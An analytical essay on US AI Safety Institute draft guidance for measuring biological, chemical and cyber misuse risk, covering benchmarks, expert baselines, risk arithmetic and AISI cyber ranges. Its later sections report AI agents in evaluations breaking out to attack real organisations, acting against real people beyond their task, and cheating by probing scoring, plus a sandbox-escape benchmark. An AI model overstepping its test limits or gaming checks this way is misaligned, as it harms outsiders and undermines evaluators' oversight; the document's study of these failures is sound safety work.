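Few developers can run an eight-week laboratory trial for every model, so much of the evidence on chemical and biological misuse comes from quicker tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes these tests in Appendix D of the second draft of its guidance, along with the actors and scenarios developers should consider when choosing them. The appendix focuses on general-purpose models that act as laboratory assistants and leaves the testing of specialised biological and chemical models, such as those that design proteins, to other guidance.

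### Actors, barriers and scenarios

The institute separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors. It suggests three non-state profiles:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to facilities;
- one person with advanced scientific training, such as a relevant doctorate;
- a lone person or small group with little expertise and few resources.

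The developer assesses each actor's scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models, including getting past safeguards. It then considers what currently stops that actor. The U.S. AI Safety Institute groups these barriers into three kinds.

| Barrier | What it includes | What a model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Scientific knowledge, practical skill, troubleshooting | Give detailed guidance, perhaps from photographs |
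| Operational | Facilities, equipment, money, time, suppliers' checks on customers | Help an actor manage with less, though it cannot supply a laboratory |
| Motivational | Having the idea, expecting to fail, fear of being identified, moral norms | Make the work look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices |

Most tests of AI models cover only part of the first row. An actor who overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones may still be unable to do much harm. The motivational barrier is unusual because a model could lower it with bad advice. Someone who wrongly believes a plan will work may attempt it.

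The institute recommends choosing a representative set of scenarios and judging each by three factors to decide which deserve detailed study. The first is severity, meaning the harm if the actor succeeds. The second is counterfactual effect, or how much the model adds to what the actor could already do, which may be very little for a professional laboratory. The third is the likelihood that models will become able to overcome the barrier in the period under study.

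NIST gives no rule for combining severity, counterfactual effect and likelihood, and the choice of rule can change how scenarios rank. Suppose a developer rates each factor from 0 to 5. Scenario A gets 5 for severity, 1 for counterfactual effect and 5 for likelihood, while scenario B gets 3, 4 and 3. Adding the ratings ranks A higher (11 to 10), but multiplying them ranks B higher (36 to 25). Multiplication fits the guidance better, because a scenario in which the model changes nothing carries no marginal risk, however severe it is.

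Developers can judge what their models do, but they know little about real attackers. NIST therefore expects government agencies to supply threat profiles and knowledge of past incidents, some of it sensitive. Past attacks are too few to give a firm baseline, so NIST also suggests structured ways to collect expert opinion. In the Delphi method, for example, experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Developers should record where the experts still disagree.

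### Benchmarks, assistant tasks and expert assessment

Apart from uplift studies, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three types of test.

| | Automated benchmark | Assistant task | Expert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Answers hundreds or thousands of questions | Gives guidance on a specific task, from a short query to a long plan | Answers specialists, who may pose as malicious users |
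| Grading | A program compares answers with a key | An expert or AI model applies a rubric, often with partial credit | Specialists judge accuracy and usefulness |
| Main cost | Writing good questions | Writing the rubric and grading long answers | Specialists' time, perhaps in several teams |
| What it misses | Whether anyone could act on the answers | Whether a person could follow the guidance | How a novice would fare with the same answers |

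An existing benchmark takes little effort to run. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on four sets of biology questions three times each, collecting almost 20,000 answers. But automatic grading can fail for trivial reasons. Some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the grading program would have treated correct answers as missing if Reflection AI had not removed the sign. On three of the four sets, the company counted refusals as wrong answers.

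Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model can sometimes find the right answer by eliminating implausible ones. The institute advises developers to write plausible wrong answers and to compare a sample of the questions with open-ended versions. Open-ended questions are closer to what a real user would ask, but they are harder to grade. To grade answers to one set of research problems, Reflection AI gave each of three AI models an expert's explanation and rubric, then used the majority's grade. This method corrects mistakes that only one model makes, but it doesn't catch those that all three share.

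Assistant tasks and expert assessment both rely on someone's judgement that an answer would be useful. For assistant tasks, NIST recommends that developers check those judgements against uplift studies where possible. If specialists rate answers highly but novices do no better with them, the ratings are a poor guide to risk. For expert assessment, NIST recommends using the same format and criteria each time, so that a change in score reflects a change in the model rather than a new group of specialists.

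### Finding out how well experts do

A model's score of 50% on a biology test is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends testing enough experts to make the average reliable, giving them suitable incentives, and letting them use all the tools and web resources they normally would. Graders should generally not know who produced an answer, and they should consider things such as completeness and speed as well as accuracy.

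Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ABC-Bench* that this is hard to do well. They tested eight AI models, working as agents, on three biology tasks that require programming, including designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. For comparison, they recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists received $200 per task and had up to five hours to finish each one. The researchers checked screenshots to make sure nobody used AI.

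Every model scored above the median expert on each task it did not refuse. However, the test required experts to write code for work they would normally do with a dedicated design tool or by hand, and some of their errors were programming errors. The experts also received no feedback between tasks. Liu and colleagues think the test probably did not capture the experts' best performance, which would make the models look better by comparison.

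For example, the 12 experts averaged 33% on the DNA design task, while the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 75%. Yet that score was only at the 58th percentile, so five experts did at least as well as the model. For the average to be as low as 33%, the other seven must have scored zero or close to it. The median expert therefore failed almost completely, and beating that person is weak evidence of expert-level skill. Several models beat all but one of the 12, which is more impressive.

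The researchers excluded refused attempts from the scores. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at one task, so their ability at it is unknown.

### Whether easy tests still have a use

The institute's remark that tests simpler than the misuse itself often have "limited utility" was based on three documents from late 2024: OpenAI's report on its o1 model, and government evaluations of o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later results support its factual claim that models often match experts, and go well beyond it.

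The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others published in 2025. It asks about practical problems in virology laboratories but excludes explicitly hazardous material. In the format SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct statement and no others. Random guessing has about a one in 1,000 chance of answering a ten-statement question correctly. The all-or-nothing scoring also explains why experts' marks look so low. A virologist who judged each statement correctly 85% of the time would get only 27% of eight-statement questions right.

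OpenAI used an easier version of the test, with one correct answer to select, when it reported on its o3 model. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on that version. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*), a nine-point improvement that the easier format had not shown.

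By late 2026, open-weight models were scoring even higher. The table gives Reflection AI's results on the text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and three other tests. For three of these tests, SecureBio gives only an upper limit for the typical expert's score.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Reflection AI's Beam | Best of 13 open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Median below 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
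| World-Class Biology (research problems) | 96 | Mean below 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Median below 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

On the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, the experts answered only questions matched to their specialities, while the models answered everything. The models' lead would probably be larger if both groups had answered the same questions. The virology figures are not directly comparable with o3's 44% because they come from a revised edition without the 172 questions that need images.

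Reed and colleagues describe a score below the experts' as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Even the weakest of the 13 models scored above that threshold on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, so a leading developer can no longer use these tests for the screening that Practice 4.1 assigns to inexpensive tests. Because the best scores are well below 100%, the tests can still show whether one model knows more than another, but only when the gap is large. The top five models on the human pathogen test were within one percentage point of each other. With 100 questions, the standard error of each score is about five points, so Beam's first place is almost no evidence that it is the best.

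Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" despite the model's high scores. The company uses that term for a model that adds nothing material to the threat compared with similar open-weight models, so the rating depends much less on whether Beam outscores the experts than on whether it outscores models that anyone can already download.

### When the results disagree

Beam ranked first of 13 models on the human pathogen test but eleventh on the DNA design task from ABC-Bench, where it passed 82% of completed attempts. It solved all ten versions of that task at least once in three tries. Depending on which result it reported, a developer could describe Beam as the best model in its class, one of the weakest, or good enough for a user who is willing to retry.

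The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects conflicting test results, since changing the tools or grading method can alter a result. It advises developers to use varied tests and to err on the side of caution when the results disagree, because wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability could be disastrous.

The advice has a price. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent and a single alarm counts, the chance of missing a dangerous model is

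0.30⁵ = about 0.2%

but the chance of flagging a harmless one is

1 − 0.90⁵ = about 41%

It makes more sense for a developer to treat an alarm as a reason to run a more realistic test than as proof of danger. Treating every alarm as proof would mean holding back many harmless models. The 0.2% figure is also too optimistic, because five sets of written questions will tend to miss the same things. Adding a different kind of test would help more than adding a sixth set of questions.

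### Harmless substitutes for dangerous work

The most realistic test would be a close match, in which people attempt essentially the same laboratory work as an attacker. NIST considers such tests generally the most reliable evidence, but they are expensive, need special facilities and can be dangerous. For dangerous agents, NIST observes that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use a safe proxy, a harmless task with similar technical demands. If no such task is available, the developer can test critical steps or similar skills.

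The usefulness of a proxy task depends on how closely it resembles the dangerous task it replaces. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that scientific and national security experts assess how well success at the proxy would predict success at the real task. It also suggests using several proxies and recording the assumptions behind them. Even a good proxy leaves some uncertainty, because nobody can check the prediction without doing the dangerous task.

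The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented on the second draft in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It praised the use of comparable tasks but wanted firmer wording, recommending that developers not conduct close-match tests on dangerous transmissible agents at all. Such tests could cause an accident or leave behind working instructions for someone to steal. The Center objected to justifying safe proxies merely on the grounds that organisations have found them valuable. It also feared that companies might feel pressure to run hazardous experiments to confirm that a worrying answer from a model was dangerous.

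The Center's request is reasonable. A developer would learn somewhat more about one model from a close match, but that information would be out of date within a year or so. A leaked protocol or an escaped agent could do lasting harm. The institute's current wording reads as a description of common practice, so a developer could ignore it without departing from the guidance.

Overall, the Center called the draft thorough and welcomed Appendix D in particular, including its focus on agents that could start an epidemic. Two of its other requests concern what developers measure:

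- **Whether safeguards work.** The Center proposed adding groups to uplift studies who use versions of the model with different levels of protection. This would show directly how much each safeguard reduces the help a person gets. But each extra group needs as many people as the others, which adds to the difficulty of recruiting a large enough sample.
- **Accidental harm.** Most people who ask a model about biology mean well, and a model could give one of them a procedure that turns out to be hazardous. The appendix gives this one sentence. Misuse tests are badly suited to finding it, because they treat a wrong answer as reassuring, whereas a wrong answer may be exactly what injures a well-meaning user.

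### Practical skill, materials and specialised models

Critics of biology benchmarks argue that knowing the answer is easier than carrying out the laboratory work. Much laboratory skill is tacit: people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues supports the critics' view, since models with high benchmark scores gave novices no detectable advantage on its main measure. Reflection AI similarly warns that its own results do not show whether a model improves anyone's work in a laboratory.

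There are two replies. First, models do pass knowledge on to the people who ask for it, at least as measured by written tests. Zhang gave novices three of the four tests in the table, as part of the experiment in which AI models made them about four times as accurate. Second, automation may make manual skill less necessary. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine, harmless DNA assembly. A person told the model where the materials were and passed on any error messages. All three attempts worked, a better record than in simulation, where the model did not always check its own work. This shows that a computer test can understate what a model achieves in practice, although three successes with a standard kit don't show that a novice could do anything harder.

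Questions about biology cannot show whether an actor could obtain materials and equipment or get past a supplier's checks. The institute recommends treating these as operational barriers and combining them with test results in the risk assessment. This is sound, but it means that a large part of the estimate depends on judgement rather than measurement. ABC-Bench covers only a few steps of a longer process and acknowledges that its tasks mainly reward writing code.

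The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's largest complaint about the first draft concerned specialised biological models. Its comment, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, argued that some of these models already met the official definition of a dual-use foundation model. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, has 98 billion parameters. Biological models are harder to test safely than chatbots. A red team that questions a chatbot is usually checking whether it reveals things experts already know, whereas testing a biological model could produce dangerous information that nobody had before. Confirming that the output was dangerous might require a laboratory experiment. The Center recommended testing these models with harmless design tasks instead.

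NIST had asked for public comment on specialised models separately in October 2024, and the second draft still left them out. In its comments on that draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for more emphasis on whether a general-purpose model could help a non-expert use a specialised one, which it found mentioned only briefly in the advice on tools. However, the appendix includes this in its list of measurable tasks, both for models that guide a person and for models that operate the specialised software themselves. A developer can therefore test for it under the existing guidance, but a general-purpose model's score will provide little evidence of the risk from the specialised model alone.

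### Reporting the results

Outsiders can judge these tests only if developers describe them properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts, sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results. They cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how the developer elicited the model's performance, the scores, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. The standard applies only to reporting, so a poor test could still meet it if the developer reported it fully.

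Reed and two colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria for individual tests. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most because a company that has not said which results would indicate danger can interpret almost any score as acceptable.

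The reports also differed in ways that would be easy to fix. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test, but it omitted expert scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. They disclose that their comparison is flawed because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

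Some details could help an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to decide case by case and gives examples of each kind.

| May be useful to publish | May be better to share with a limited group |
|---|---|
| The general method for creating scenarios | Detailed scenarios and threat profiles |
| Broad categories of actor | Risk estimates for particular scenarios |
| The factors used to rank scenarios | Newly discovered routes to harm |
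| How the developer chose its experts | Information about specific pathogens, or how to acquire or use an agent |

The NIST guidance also warns that details that are harmless on their own may be dangerous in combination, and that export controls and rules on dual-use research may limit what a company can disclose.

A developer can have sensitive details checked without publishing them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, it can give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for elicitation methods, which might be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. They also suggest publishing only one example question, with the sensitive words removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues similarly published the scores for all three tasks but withheld the prompt for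 the most sensitive one.

These arrangements protect the public only if the third party has enough access and independence to disagree with the developer. They also concentrate the most dangerous findings in a few places, so the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to specify that anyone who holds unpublished results or runs a platform for sharing them should meet appropriate cybersecurity standards.

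## Measuring cyber misuse risk

Attacks on computer networks happen every day, so a developer assessing cyber misuse can start from records of real losses. Such records barely exist for biological attacks. The developer can also safely test a model on real software or a copy of a company network, as long as the test stays isolated. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses both advantages in Appendix E of the second draft. Its method starts with the harm attackers already do and then estimates how a model might change it.

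### From present losses to added risk

The developer first chooses one kind of attack and one type of attacker. Security teams usually classify attackers by motive and sophistication, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests using their categories. Some groups write their own tools and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Others rely on tools that anyone can get. A model that finds simple flaws in websites might greatly help the less sophisticated groups but hardly help the more sophisticated ones.

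The next step is to estimate the baseline, meaning the harm this kind of attack already does each year. Published data on cybercrime can help. NIST advises counting both indirect losses, such as sales a company misses while its systems are down, and the cost of defences. For harms with no obvious price, such as lost privacy, a developer can use what companies pay to prevent them, or a measure other than money.

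As an invented example, suppose 200 criminal groups each attack 50 small companies a year with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One attack in 50 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly harm is

200 × 50 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $100 million

A model could raise this figure in three ways:

- Automation: the model takes over slow work, such as researching targets, so each group can carry out more attacks.
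- Attainment: a larger share of attacks succeed, for instance because the model lets a group use techniques it could not afford before.
- Accessibility: more people can carry out the attack, for instance because the model coaches beginners through each stage.

The institute gives a worked example for automation. Suppose a model takes over a task that fills 20% of the time a group spends on each attack. Each attack now needs 80% as much of the group's time, so in a year the group can carry out

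1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

times as many. If nothing else changes, the harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline. The added risk is the difference, 0.25 times the baseline, or $25 million in the ransomware example.

The number of attacks rises much faster than the share of work the model takes over.

| Share of working time the model takes over | Attacks per group, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
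| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

A developer that cannot distinguish 90% automation from 95% therefore cannot distinguish a tenfold increase from a twentyfold one. This matters more now that models can work as agents and carry out several stages of an attack by themselves.

To extend the example, suppose the same model also raises the success rate from 2% to 2.2% (1.1 times) and the number of groups from 200 to 240 (1.2 times). The harm is then

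1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.65

times the baseline. The groups would carry out 15,000 attacks a year, of which 330 would succeed at a cost of $165 million. The added risk of $65 million is larger than the $55 million that the three increases would give if the developer simply added them up, because the new groups also attack more often and succeed more often.

Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. If each factor is between 1.1 and 1.5, the product is between 1.33 and 3.38, so the added risk could be anywhere from a third of the baseline to more than twice the baseline.

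### Why the effect may be smaller or larger

Even if a model only automated attackers' work, the U.S. AI Safety Institute doubts that harm would rise in proportion to the number of attacks. Its example of a 25% rise in attacks assumes perfect efficiency. If checking the model's work used up a quarter of the time saved, attacks would rise by 18%.

Extra targets may also be harder to attack, since criminals probably choose the easiest ones first. In the ransomware example, automation alone would add 2,500 attacks a year. If only 1% of those succeeded, the groups would gain 25 successes instead of 50, and the harm would rise to only 1.125 times the baseline. A group might not attack more at all if it lacks people to launder the ransoms rather than time. For this reason, the institute recommends looking for what currently limits each type of attacker.

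The effect can be larger than the product if cheaper attacks make new victims worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a very small firm costs a group $120 in labour and brings in $5,000 one time in 50, or $100 on average. The group would leave such firms alone. Cutting the labour by 20% lowers the cost to $96, which makes every firm of that size worth attacking. The institute suggests using economic models of cybercrime to find such cases. It also expects scale to matter especially in cyber misuse, because software can repeat an automated attack without waiting for a person to act in the physical world.

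Multiplying the three factors has two further problems. Attackers newly enabled by the model are probably less skilled than existing groups, so giving them the same success rate overstates the harm. The factors also leave out the size of each loss. A model that helped groups pick richer victims could double the harm without changing the number of attacks or how many succeeded.

The baseline also changes over time. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Loss figures since then will include some attacks that relied on models, so they are closer to a post-AI baseline.

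The institute advises developers to work out the direction of such effects and correct for them. Because no method is widely accepted yet, it also encourages developers to publish their assumptions so that security researchers can challenge them.

### Rare attacks with severe consequences

Yearly losses are a poor guide to attacks that happen very rarely, such as one that shuts down a national power grid. For these, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a different formula:

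added risk = impact × (likelihood with the model − likelihood without it)

Suppose such an attack would cost $20 billion, and a model would raise its annual likelihood from 0.5% to 0.8%. The added risk is $20 billion × 0.003, or $60 million a year.

That is close to the $65 million from ransomware, but the ransomware losses would occur every year, spread over many companies. The attack on the grid would probably not happen for decades, and would then do $20 billion of damage at once. A government could reasonably worry more about the grid, so a developer should report impact and likelihood separately as well as multiplied together.

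No test can measure a rise in likelihood from 0.5% to 0.8%. The institute suggests combining independent estimates from experts or studying major past attacks. But experts' estimates can differ widely. If one expert put the new likelihood at 0.6% and another at 1.5%, the added risk would be $20 million by the first estimate and $200 million by the second. Past attacks are more useful for deciding which scenarios to consider. Several of the most costly were worms, programs that spread between computers on their own.

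### Testing on real code and simulated networks

Estimates of automation, attainment and accessibility all depend on what the model can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the term "direct measurement" for testing a model on real or realistic systems. To test whether a model can find vulnerabilities, evaluators can collect open-source programs with known vulnerabilities, or plant vulnerabilities in other programs, and then check its findings against the known and planted ones.

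Each approach has a weakness. The model's training data may include descriptions of the known vulnerabilities, and planted ones may look less natural than real mistakes. In a real program, the model may also find a genuine flaw that nobody had recorded, which automatic scoring would count as an error.

False alarms matter whenever a person has to check the results. Suppose one model reports 20 flaws, of which 10 are real, and another reports 500, of which 15 are real. The second model found more real flaws, but if each report takes an hour to check, an attacker using it would spend about 33 hours per real flaw, compared with two hours using the first.

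Evaluators test longer attacks in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The model may have to keep its access after breaking in, move from machine to machine and avoid common defences. When the institute wrote the appendix in January 2025, there were few such tests of whole networks. The institute also considered automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) less mature than other cyber tests, because people have to respond to the model. A cyber range without simulated employees doesn't test social engineering.

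Evaluators can also have an expert use the model to attempt a real task. This can reveal what a skilled attacker might do with the model, but the model's contribution is hard to separate from the expert's. The institute therefore considers such tests more useful for exploring a risk than for comparing models.

### Comparing models on hacking puzzles

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests using capture-the-flag puzzles from competitions to compare a model with other models or with people, because the puzzles support only relative conclusions. It describes two inferences from poor results. A new model that does worse on the puzzles than models that are already public is unlikely to be much better than them at finding real vulnerabilities. A model that fails puzzles that experts solve quickly is unlikely to manage real work that takes experts much longer. Both inferences assume that puzzles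 and real attacks require similar skills, and the institute recommends checking this assumption with several independent experts.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, assessed Kimi K3, a model whose weights Moonshot AI was about to publish. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the latest leading models. This gives only limited reassurance about publishing the weights, because the leading models were closed and their developers could add safeguards that users cannot remove. A comparison with earlier open models would show more about what the release added.

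Poor results are becoming rarer on cyber tests, as they are on the biology tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The U.S. institute recommends checking a benchmark's depth, which is its range of difficulty and room for higher scores, and its breadth, which is how much of the variety of real attacks it covers.

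By May 2026, AISI's own set of self-contained cyber tasks had too few long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, although AISI had deliberately limited how much text it could process. Six tasks are too few to show how reliable the model is on long tasks in general. If they were a random sample, a model able to do only 61% of such tasks would still solve all six about one time in 20.

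The shortage of hard tasks also made the rate of progress difficult to measure. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, but AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up or these two models were exceptions.

Adding harder levels is only a partial solution, because people and models find different things difficult. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, runs tests on real software and hardware in four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

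| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite level leaves room to measure future progress. But both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so either the labels don't match what is hard for a model or each level has too few challenges to give a stable result. A developer that planned to treat a model as a concern only once it reached the Hard level would have misread both sets of scores.

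### AISI's 32-step network

AISI began building cyber ranges partly because of the limits of capture-the-flag tests, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected database.

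| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not listed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not listed |

The difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be luck. If two models were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gives better evidence that the newer version had improved. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but the newer version did so in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so a developer that tests only one version before release can miss a real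 change.

Later models did better. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. An attempt with the largest budget cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Falling costs are directly relevant to automation and accessibility, although an attempt with a cheaper model may be less likely to succeed.

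### Networks with and without defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff to stop the attacker and lacks common defensive software. It also does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

The missing defenders affect successes and failures differently. A model that fails on an undefended network will probably fail on the same network when someone is guarding it. A success is harder to interpret. Suppose a model always completes the 32 steps when nobody is watching, but on a monitored network each step carries a 3% chance of a detection that ends the attack. Its chance of completing the attack is

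0.97³² = about 38%

With a 10% chance of detection at each step, the chance that the attack succeeds falls to about 3%. Whether 3% is reassuring depends on the threat profile. It could be enough for criminals who attack thousands of companies, but not for a spy agency that wants to get into only one.

Evaluators also can't simply apply such a correction to existing results. A test that doesn't penalize setting off alarms gives the model no incentive to avoid them. On a monitored network, it might use quieter methods, which might be slower or beyond its ability. Evaluators can only find out by running the test with defenders.

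AISI has since taken a step in that direction. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) presented results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to take administrative control of the research network without being given a login. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

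Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The result is clear, but a single range has limited depth. A test that one model always fails and the next always passes gives little warning of rising capability. The two models that passed now differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

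Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits on the result. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to attacks. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A network configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI plans to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

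Other differences could make a real network easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security adds that a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

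Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. That seems a fair reading. The December result extends AISI's April conclusion from weakly defended networks to better-protected ones that nobody is monitoring.

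Defenders can also use these times for planning. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, so a company that reviews its alerts once a day might not notice an intruder until after the attack was over.

For the risk estimate, Zero Energy is mainly evidence about automation, since the models worked without human help. It shows less about attainment, because the models had no security team to get past. The effect on accessibility is also uncertain. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result does not show what a beginner could do with the public versions. Safeguards may delay wider access only briefly, however, as Help Net Security quotes Haigh as expecting open models with similar abilities during 2027.

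### Tests that reached real organisations

The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects direct measurement to take place in isolated, simulated or otherwise harmless settings. Under Objective 4, it also tells developers to avoid causing harm when measuring dangerous activities. But none of the eight recommendations in Practice 4.1 covers how to keep a model within its test environment, and in several 2026 evaluations, the models' activity reached real organisations.

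In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's July article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

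AISI had an incident too, and reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design, and was ready to resume most of its testing.

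These incidents show a conflict within Practice 4.1, because some of the tools a model needs to perform at its best also let it harm outsiders. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. That protected outsiders and kept the models from looking up answers, but an attacker's model could look things up, so the result may understate what it could do. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving the model an offline copy of useful reference material.

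Cheating creates a similar danger. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack separately, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. In July, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators have usually treated cheating as a threat to a score's accuracy, but it may also harm other organisations if a model looks for shortcuts outside the test.

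The incidents also give some evidence about real defences, which simulated networks have mostly lacked. Booz Allen Hamilton treats the Hugging Face attack as proof that a model can carry out every stage of an attack in the real world. The attack is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that models can break into an organisation that did not agree to the test, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because nobody chose the target at random or counted comparable attempts elsewhere. It also does not show that models can avoid detection, since Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

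The order of those discoveries is a good reason to monitor evaluations as they run. Developers also have reason to test the isolation before testing a new model's hacking skills. In March 2026, AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the closed environments evaluators use. An environment that passes once still needs retesting, because a stronger model may find a way out that an earlier one missed. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did.

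## Red-teaming the safeguards

AISI ran its Zero Energy test with the models' safeguards off and described the results as a minimum for what the models could do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Practice 4.1 covers this kind of capability test. To find out whether a criminal could get the same help from the public version of GPT-6 Astra, a developer needs to follow Practice 4.2, in which a red team tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would.

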